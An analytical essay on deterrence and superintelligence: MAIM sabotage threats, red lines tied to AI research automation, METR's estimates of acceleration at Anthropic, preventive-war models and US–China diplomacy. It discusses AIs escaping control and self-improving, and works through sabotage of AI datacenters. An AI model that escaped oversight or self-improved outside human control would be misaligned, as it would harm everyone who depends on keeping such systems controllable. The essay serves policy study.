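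They are not confident that a ban would last, because people may eventually be able to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They think sharing safety research, which requires no inspectors or penalties, is more practical. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so whoever discovers how to control one has good reason to tell everyone. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

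Research that helps states keep control of their AI may also make racing more attractive by making it safer. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, cutting the chance that racing ends in disaster from 15 to 5 per cent raises the threshold at which equal states will pause together from 1.6 to 2.9. The racer's head start also shrinks, because the model ties safety to speed. The world might still be better off, since any race would be less likely to end in disaster. But the same research would help a state dominate the others, so it would not reassure a government that mainly fears a rival's success.

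Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a race has begun. They say China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that most of the talk of a race comes from Americans, including technology companies that want to avoid regulation. If Beijing came to believe this talk, it might start racing in earnest. This is a good reason to use the word "race" carefully, but China's public behavior is limited evidence of what it is doing, because the state would not advertise a secret project. The head of the Chinese company Alibaba has also announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion in investment.

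### Would an agreement hold without force?

Hendrycks and colleagues, like Yudkowsky, expect states to break any agreement not backed by a threat of force. They might be right, because in the Subversion case the laggard may see a pause as its best opportunity, even if the leader sincerely wants to pause.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an agreement can include inspections and penalties without anyone threatening an attack. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Penalties would have to be very strong, and might have to apply even to small violations. They concede that few concrete proposals exist for penalties that would sway a major power.

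The model by Roussel and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large the penalty for racing would need to be. With two equal states and $W=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $C=1$, a state that races while its rival pauses can expect a payoff of 0.57, compared with 0.50 if both pause. A penalty worth a little over 7 per cent of victory would remove the incentive to race if it always applied. But a state that had just won the race to superintelligence might ignore the sanctions. If the penalty applied only when the racing state lost, which would happen about 18 per cent of the time, it would have to be worth about 40 per cent of victory.

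Sanctions therefore have to hurt before the race is over, and other states have to detect the cheating early enough to impose them. They would probably come too late against a country that already has enough chips, as would the embargo in the middle-power agreement. In that case, the supporters of force have the stronger argument, as long as they can show that an attack would succeed with acceptable consequences.

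But threats also require a good deal of agreement between governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction works only if the main powers already believe that their rivals consider advanced AI dangerous enough to attack. Governments that frightened would also have a much stronger motive to accept inspections and a pause, so a threat adds most when one government is frightened and another isn't.

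### What governments have said

As of 5 December 2026, no government appears to have publicly declared that it would disable a rival's superintelligence project. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to talk, and the United States has restricted China's access to chips, but neither has announced a red line for superintelligence and how it would respond to anyone who crossed it.

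The title of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan includes the phrase "Winning the Race". Rendall and colleagues report that the administration has promised to remove regulations that might slow American companies, and that Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They see little sign that the administration cares whether a superintelligence would be under control.

The US government's main tool against rivals is the supply of chips, which it has used inconsistently. It agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Then, on 19 November 2026, a new rule began to require licences for advanced chips in datacenters that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These controls put pressure on China's AI industry, but they are not the kind of doctrine Hendrycks and colleagues describe. They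 apply whether or not China is trying to build a superintelligence, so China can't avoid them by not trying to build one.

In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, differed from the White House by calling for the industry to pace its frontier development. A company can't commit a state to act against a rival, and slowing down leaves open how to deal with countries that carry on. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Amodei had earlier said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Slowing down while keeping democracies ahead requires either China's agreement or some way of holding China back, such as chip controls, which are much milder than sabotage.

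After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, but gave no date. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had issued no similar statement. Trump also told reporters that he had raised cybersecurity with Xi Jinping, and that Xi had talked about American attacks. Hacking is the kind of sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on, but complaining about it is very different from warning a rival not to build superintelligence.

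At their September meeting in Washington, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). This principle has no penalty attached. A Fudan University commentary, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), said the May visit had helped make discussion of AI more pragmatic, though this is an academic view and not Beijing's official position.

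On 21 July, Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side of the planned AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). Trump confirmed the report two days later. The subjects were to include regulating powerful models that could change the military balance or help attackers disable critical infrastructure.

On 25 September, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing did not immediately comment.

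According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for the technology in general. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could therefore be entirely about AI that already exists.

The incident channel could still be useful. If an American training run failed for no obvious reason, Washington could ask Beijing about it before assuming the worst, and either side could warn the other about an AI that had escaped. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that states might mistake sabotage for the start of a war, and the channel would partly address this. But it does not oblige either country to slow down, and it carries no penalty for lying.

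On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

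Burnham's warning about self-improving AI is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call intelligence recursion, the development they most want to deter, but his response is very different. Independent checks might reveal that a country had started such a project, but the compact's announced outline includes no penalty for doing so. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so for now no dedicated law would back the compact, even in Britain.

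## Would the threat stop a determined rival?

No government has yet threatened to disable a rival's superintelligence project, so the debate over whether such a threat would work has been mostly theoretical. Several critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) published objections in 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered them that September. In late 2026, Anthropic and its outside evaluators released figures relevant to two disputed questions, how easily a rival could recognize an intelligence recursion and how much hardware a leading project needs.

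### What a deterrent needs

David Abecassis, who later worked on MIRI's draft treaty, sets out seven conditions for deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). They come down to four requirements:

1. A line that the rival knows about and the threatening state can monitor. The rival must also be unable to get what it wants without crossing it.
2. The ability to carry out the threat.
3. The will to carry it out, despite what it will cost the state that made it.
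4. A cost to the rival that outweighs the prize, and a rival government that takes costs into account.

Abecassis gives the example of American efforts to deter China from invading Taiwan. Washington deliberately leaves its response unclear, but the line is fairly clear, because everyone would notice an invasion. Abecassis thinks MAIM has trouble with all four requirements, most of all with the line.

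### Why a state might race anyway

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the American research organization RAND, doubt that even a credible threat would stop a determined rival. They argue that a government that ignored the threat might lose its AI programme to sabotage, but would then be in much the same position as if it had obeyed and given the programme up. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and try to answer it.

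An invented example shows how much depends on the details. Let $V$ be the value of winning the race, $C$ the cost of the programme, $s$ the chance that sabotage stops it, and $D$ any punishment beyond the loss of the programme. If staying out costs nothing, racing pays when

$$(1-s)V - C - sD > 0$$

Take $V=100$, $C=10$ and $s=0.8$. With no punishment, racing is worth 10 on average, even though it fails four times out of five. Sabotage alone would deter this state only if it worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise the punishment has to exceed 12.5, which is more than the programme cost. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different figures:

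| The state's situation | Racing pays unless $D$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| It loses nothing by stopping | 12.5 |
| It has already spent the 10 | 25 |
| It loses 30 to a rival if it stops or if its project fails | 20 |
| It loses 30 to a rival only if it stops | 50 |
| It loses nothing by stopping, and better security cuts $s$ to 0.5 | 80 |

The RAND objection is strongest when a project is already under way. The rival government has already spent the money, so without extra punishment it has no reason to stop as long as sabotage might fail.

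The figure of 50 applies if a state that races avoids losing to its rival even when sabotage ruins its own project, perhaps because it sabotages the rival's project in return. If a failed race instead leaves the state as far behind as stopping would, a punishment above 20 is enough.

The threatening state could remove this loss by agreeing to stop as well. In the example, a promise to stop that the rival believed would do as much as an extra punishment of 7.5 to 37.5. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. A threat paired with an offer to stop is therefore much more likely to work than one from a state that plans to keep racing.

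Hendrycks and Khoja reply to RAND that even a rival that keeps racing will have to divert money from research to protection. But that protection may also reduce the chance of sabotage. If the state in the example spends another 10 on protection and the chance of sabotage stays at 80 per cent, racing only breaks even. If the spending cuts the chance to 70 per cent, racing is worth exactly as much as before.

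Proponents have a stronger case that threats could change a rival's methods. States could reserve their most severe threats for especially dangerous kinds of research, above all recursive self-improvement, and so push a rival towards safer ones. A government needs less persuading to change its methods than to abandon superintelligence, because it gives up only the advantage of the more dangerous method over the safer one. This works only if other states can tell which method the rival is using.

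Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would race at all costs if it expected a strong response. They may be right, but the response they describe escalates steadily and could go beyond disabling the project. That brings them closer to Abecassis, who argues that damage to the AI project alone would be too small a penalty.

### How much sabotage could achieve

Abecassis expects that sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware may be harder to disable all at once, because it comes in different types and several companies may operate it.

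Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies in an AI race. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both then continued more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development in an exercise, but admits that the sample is small.

If sabotage only delays a project, the threat has to include broader punishment, and the required punishment grows with the prize. With a prize of 1,000 in the example, $D$ would have to exceed about 240, or 24 times the cost of the programme. Abecassis thinks both governments may see the stakes as nearly unlimited, since each could imagine dominating the world or being dominated. But governments often dislike risk, and some might refuse an 80 per cent chance of losing an enormous investment even if racing looked worthwhile on average.

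The three RAND critics doubt that either the United States or China could do enough damage to the other. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of the three, restates their view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This objection is strong against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but weaker against a plan to disable one project, which may depend on a few very large datacenters.

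A delay might also be enough for a frightened state. A reader defending MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* argues that the danger comes from the gap between countries, so even stealing a rival's model could count as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap. By the same reasoning, a six-month delay could wipe out a six-month lead.

On that view, the tabletop exercises are not so damaging to the case for MAIM. A government that mainly fears domination could tolerate a contest in which both sides keep slowing each other down, but one that fears losing control of AI would gain only time, since both sides would still be moving towards that outcome.

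### Whether leaders would go through with it

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders would have the will to attack. Leaders would have to be very confident that a rival was about to dominate them, and they would have to accept a risk of war. People regard training an AI as ordinary business but firing missiles at a datacenter as outrageous, so a leader who waited for certainty might never act.

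A threatened country can also make its own threats. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 nuclear policy review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders would have to weigh this before launching even a cyberattack.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, and say that militaries prepare such attacks anyway. Their answer is more convincing about whether a state could attack than about whether it would. A political leader still has to order a prepared attack, and attitudes might have only a few years to change before the rival finishes.

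Mazarr also argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks may be able to use it to prevent the attack. The threat could therefore lose its force just as the danger became impossible to deny. A leader who understood this would want to attack early, when the evidence of danger was weakest.

Delaney's one-in-four estimate for MAIM rests on three claims. The one most directly about deterrence is that Washington would back down after serious Chinese sabotage. Delaney thinks American voters would care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that the United States could get most of what it wanted without dominance.

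American leaders might see a settlement as weakness, or think the threat is a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that led to nothing. Delaney suggests that China could show it was serious with smaller attacks before anyone considered missiles. If Washington expected to be sabotaged and then back down, it would do better not to start the project, or to start it in secret. A threat that deterred a cautious government could therefore push a more determined one into secrecy, making it even harder for rivals to tell whether it had crossed the line.

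The RAND critics would drop the threat altogether. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would also hide, disperse and harden its AI systems and keep up with the other's progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make American AI more resilient. This advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. In the example, if better security cuts the chance of sabotage to one half, the punishment needed rises to 80.

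Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to affect some fields much sooner than others, so that no country gets an overwhelming advantage all at once. If he is right, the prize for being first is smaller than Hendrycks and colleagues believe, and rivals have less reason to race. With a prize of 40, the state in the example would not race against an 80 per cent chance of sabotage even if it faced no punishment. The case for dropping the threat therefore depends a good deal on whether AI progress stays gradual once AIs do most of the research.

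### Vague and precise red lines

Several critics say MAIM can't work without a clear line. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis worry about "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that developers themselves can't reliably predict a new model's abilities and can improve it considerably after training. A foreign government would have to judge those abilities from a distance. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, warns that governments watching only chips and datacenters could miss a breakthrough in algorithms.

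Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a useful red line, and that deterrence doesn't always need a precise one. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. The law also constrains people with vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. They want governments to start with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it through regular talks.

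Delaney gives a similar example. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably send jets across the border more often if it knew nothing would happen.

These examples show that a threat can work when the response is uncertain, but they are less helpful for cases where nobody can tell whether the act has happened. NATO can see a jet on radar, and an attack that shuts down a power grid is obvious. Courts interpret vague laws, and people can learn from earlier cases, but there would be no equivalent of a court to settle a dispute over how much of a laboratory's research its AIs were doing.

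Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. But the early steps on their ladder are covert, and a laboratory that blames a failed training run on a software fault will not know it was warned. The sabotage has to be noticeable to work as a warning, which gives up some of the safety of acting in secret.

Abecassis also finds the monitoring plan circular. Under *Superintelligence Strategy*, states would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with spying and add inspections later. This is plausible if spies can at least establish that a large automated project exists, but much less so if they have to tell a project that is 80 per cent automated from one that is 100 per cent automated.

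### The recursion trigger in 2026

Only fully autonomous research counts as recursion, but by late 2026 AI was already doing much of the work. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merges, according to the company's essay *When AI builds itself*, quoted in Air Street Press's *Turning compute into intelligence*.

Code is only part of AI research, which also requires choosing experiments and enough computing power to run them. The 2026 post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast.

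In November, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated a much larger speed-up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index that combines benchmark scores, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of this.

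*nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes a different explanation, that Anthropic's models may have sped up because of a change in training that had reached OpenAI's a year earlier. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's did not speed up then. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included every developer's models. The improvement is real under either explanation, but it is much weaker evidence of a coming recursion if a change in training caused it.

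A speed-up that falls well short of full automation could still matter to a rival. If a company six months ahead works at twice the old pace for a year while its nearest rival continues at the old pace, its lead grows to a year and a half, even though people are still involved in the research. A government worried about the gap would want to act on the speed-up, but under the definition it would have to wait for full autonomy.

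A determined rival might not have to wait long for AI that can automate AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Todd's forecast extends a recent trend that could easily break.

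A foreign government would find it very hard to tell when the line had been crossed, because even people with inside access disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

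The published assessment omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. METR says that researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to interpret much of that evidence. A foreign intelligence service would probably have less evidence, and its government might have to use it to decide whether to attack.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

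People working on voluntary slowdowns of AI development have run into the same problem. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) wanted a rule for deciding which uses of computing power make AI more capable. They concluded that no definition could track this perfectly, and chose to count too much rather than too little. That is sensible for a spending limit, where a mistake deprives a company of some chips. With a red line backed by force, the same mistake could lead to an attack on a harmless project.

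A numerical limit might be easier to enforce. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how poorly a model predicts text before its developers train it to solve problems and follow instructions. Kaplan sees advantages in the idea but points out that the measure ignores this later training. A laboratory could therefore stay within the limit while making its models much better at research.

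Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Dario Amodei wants the law to set a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If rival governments could check these numbers, they would have a better red line than "fully autonomous". For now, the figures come from the companies, which would have a reason to lower them if a high number might get their datacenters attacked.

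Abecassis's objection to the trigger looks stronger than it did in 2025. A state that waits for full autonomy may have very little time to respond. If it acts on partial autonomy, it has to threaten work leading companies already do every day. The months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take would allow time to respond, but only if other states knew when it had begun. Abecassis would draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters, before the dangerous research begins. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that inspections could support earlier lines, so they and Abecassis may not be far apart.

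### Whether disabling hardware would be enough

A red line based on chips is easier to monitor, and chips are also an obvious target for an attack. Both uses depend on dangerous AI needing a lot of hardware.

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the best in the world.

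Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said that a regulatory threshold of $10^{26}$ operations could miss some highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, the company has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$.

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 H100-equivalents, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second, and an attack destroys 90 per cent of them. The remaining 10,000 would need

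$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{4}\times10^{15}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

or just under four months, to complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations. Even a very successful attack could therefore leave enough hardware to train a model on the scale of most of the year's Claude releases.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, feared that this was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller ones might soon be dangerous or might be already. A reply noted that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so the largest could still have used more than $10^{26}$ operations. An attack on hardware would hurt a project more if it depended on models of that size.

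A laboratory needs chips for training runs and also for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan thinks computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithms that work much better in large training runs than in small ones. In an invented example, one algorithm makes a run of $10^{20}$ operations only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of $10^{25}$ operations four times as efficient. A project forced to use much less hardware could therefore also lose some of the benefit of its best ideas.

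A recursion would be especially vulnerable to an attack on its datacenters, because its researchers are AIs that run on the chips there. Unlike human researchers, they could not keep thinking while their datacenter was out of action. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of the chips running 10,000 AI researchers, about 1,000 could continue at the same speed, and they would have to share the remaining chips with their experiments.

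The laboratory would probably keep copies of its models and everything it had learned, so it could resume at full speed once it had enough chips. To stop it permanently, the attacker would have to cut off its supply of chips or attack again whenever it rebuilt. If algorithms kept improving elsewhere, the laboratory would need fewer chips each time.

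## Would carrying out the threat start a war?

If an attacker has to strike a laboratory again each time it is rebuilt, every strike gives the laboratory's government a new reason to retaliate. A weak government might tolerate repeated strikes, but the leading AI projects are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

A declaration could lead to war in several ways. The state that made it might strike a nuclear-armed rival, which might retaliate. It might strike a harmless project because its spies had misunderstood what they saw. The rival might mistake limited sabotage for the start of a wider attack, or might protect its computers so well against hackers that only missiles could stop the project.

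### When leaders attack to prevent a loss of power

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of a preventive war over AI to be low in absolute terms. They treat the question as political rather than technical, assuming that rapid progress towards AGI continues and asking what would lead a government to choose war. They build a framework of variables that affect this choice, apply it to AGI and work through three scenarios.

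A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, speaks of preventive military action more generally, which is useful because a state can bomb a datacenter without a war following. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its four main variables:

1. The kind of shift in power that leaders expect.
2. How well the different ways of preventing it would work.
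3. What each of them would cost.
4. Whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is coming anyway, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

An attack is most likely when leaders expect a large shift that will leave them at the mercy of a hostile rival, and also think that force would stop it without unacceptable losses. A government that expects an attack to end in general war has little to gain from it, however much it fears the rival's AI. The speed of the shift also matters. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the state that is behind may think it has time to catch up, but it would lose that hope if AI rapidly improved itself.

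RAND's exercises offer some support for emphasizing what leaders believe. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first state to build it wanted a more aggressive American response. That response would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. People in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences, so this is better evidence that such a belief makes leaders more aggressive than of how far a president would go.

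Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI has seen what it can do and might use it to make an attack succeed, while a state without AGI would have to decide to go to war based only on a forecast.

MAIM is mainly about states that are behind, so the finding counts against its prediction that they will attack. But it is not very reassuring, because those states fear that a leading state would bomb their laboratories to stay ahead. A doctrine that declares superintelligence projects intolerable would also give the leading state a ready-made justification for doing so.

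### Would leaders risk nuclear war?

Rendall and colleagues also have doubts about preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not eliminate a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they think this could change if a rival's leading AIs were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of self-improvement. Leaders might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, to keep the rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

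President John F. Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. Suppose a leader accepted the lower figure for a strike on a datacenter and expected the war to kill half of humanity. The strike would have to cut the risk of human extinction by about 17 percentage points to be worthwhile, using the same simple count of lives applied earlier to Yudkowsky's proposal. Few people think a single strike could achieve that. But a government that fears domination may not count lives this way, and Kennedy did not have to weigh the risk of war against a risk of extinction by AI.

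The Cuban missile crisis supports the claim that a leader will run a high risk of nuclear war, but gives much less support to the claim that the leader will do so by attacking. Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the missile sites, but he chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader time to back down, and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Rendall and colleagues' argument also depends on an intelligence explosion being evident, but such an explosion would not show up in photographs as plainly as the missiles did in American spy planes' photographs of Cuba.

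Some people in Washington have begun to consider the option. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, urged American agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, including strikes on datacenters before the AGI was finished. He also wanted them to weigh the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, replied that striking datacenters because of what they might do would be reckless.

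The danger of waiting depends partly on whether nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If so, a country with a secure arsenal has less reason to attack, and its rival has more reason to fear retaliation. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear of losing its arsenal could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

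They also worry that an AI race would raise the stakes over Taiwan and its chip factories, so a war over AI might begin with a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, without any attack on a datacenter.

### The "suicide region"

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, the finance researcher David Tan argues that the scale of a possible catastrophe makes rivals more careful in a nuclear standoff but not in a race to AGI. Tan uses "preemption" to mean deploying AGI before a rival does, and no one in the model attacks anyone.

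In Tan's nuclear case, a first strike pays only if the value of winning, $V$, exceeds

$$V^* = \frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, $D$ the damage if it fails and $I$ the cost of trying. A larger $D$ always raises the bar.

In the AGI version, $\pi$ becomes the probability that the AGI is safe, $D$ the damage that each state suffers if it isn't, and $I$ the cost of deployment. Let $S$ be the share of the prize that goes to the state that comes second. The two states can then expect

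$$\text{First} = (1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

$$\text{Second} = S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The expected damage, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same in both lines, because an AGI that escapes control ruins everyone. It therefore cancels out when a state compares coming first with coming second. As long as $S$ is below one half, going first is better whenever

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

and $D$ has disappeared. With $I=1$, $\pi=0.5$ and a winner that takes everything ($S=0$), the two thresholds are:

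| Damage $D$ | A nuclear first strike pays if $V$ exceeds | Deploying AGI first beats coming second if $V$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 102 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 10,002 | 2 |

When $S=0$, the middle column also shows how valuable AGI would have to be to justify its own risks. Tan calls the range between the two figures the *suicide region*, where states deploy an AGI that they expect to leave them worse off. For example, if $D$ is 100 and AGI is worth 50, a state expects to lose 26 by deploying first and 50 by coming second, so it deploys. Raising $D$ widens the region.

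The result depends heavily on what happens if a state waits. Waiting keeps the peace in the nuclear model, but in the AGI model it means that the rival deploys an equally dangerous system. If waiting might instead lead the rival to wait too, the expected damage would no longer be the same either way, and the risk of catastrophe would again be a reason for restraint. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found mutual restraint to be stable when states choose before the race starts and fear disaster more than they value the lead, whereas Tan's model covers a race already under way. The model explains well how fear of a rival can overwhelm fear of the technology, but it can't show that states have reached that point.

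The problem gets worse when a state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If it thinks its own AGI has a 0.6 probability of being safe and its rival's has 0.5, then with damage of $D=100$, going first is worth an extra 10, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The damage affects the decision again, but now the greater it is, the more reason the state has to hurry.

Tan's model leaves out the most important option here, which is to attack the rival. Suppose a state that cannot deploy first could reliably stop its rival by force. Letting the rival go ahead means an expected loss of $(1-\pi)D$, which is 50 if $D$ is 100 and 500 if $D$ is 1,000. The state would do better to attack whenever the expected loss from the resulting war was smaller than that. So even though the prospect of catastrophe fails to discourage deployment, it could still encourage an attack, and the incentive would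 grow with the severity of the expected catastrophe.

Tan argues that inspections calm the race while they show that both sides are far from AGI. Near the end, they may show the trailing state that it is about to lose, and it may then rush out an unsafe system. The same finding could also lead it to attack. Tan's remedy is to share the prize. In the example with $D=100$, the second state would need a guaranteed share of about 49.5 per cent to close the suicide region completely, and each state would have to trust the other to hand over that share if it won.

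### Mistakes about what a rival is doing

In these models, the players know the figures, but in practice a government would be guessing at most of them from intelligence reports. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND warn that under MAIM each side would watch the other's AI "with an intensity verging on paranoia", producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to keep order.

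Delaney is less worried that China would be uninformed. China has capable intelligence services, and security at American AI projects is probably too weak to keep them from following technical developments. That would make a strike on an imaginary project less likely. But Beijing would still have to work out what the developments meant, and even METR and Anthropic, which have access to internal data, have disagreed about that.

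In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led the American military to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to the report, the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce the report (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). The cargo had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Officials discovered the error shortly before the operation was due to begin (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

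The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the account to four anonymous sources. Biddle's headline overstates the facts, since boarding the ship might have caused a serious crisis without causing a war. But the incident is relevant to MAIM, because intelligence agencies have looked for nuclear components for decades and have far less experience judging whether a foreign laboratory has automated its research. It is somewhat encouraging that somebody caught the mistake, but doing so took time, which the more aggressive players in RAND's exercises thought the government did not have.

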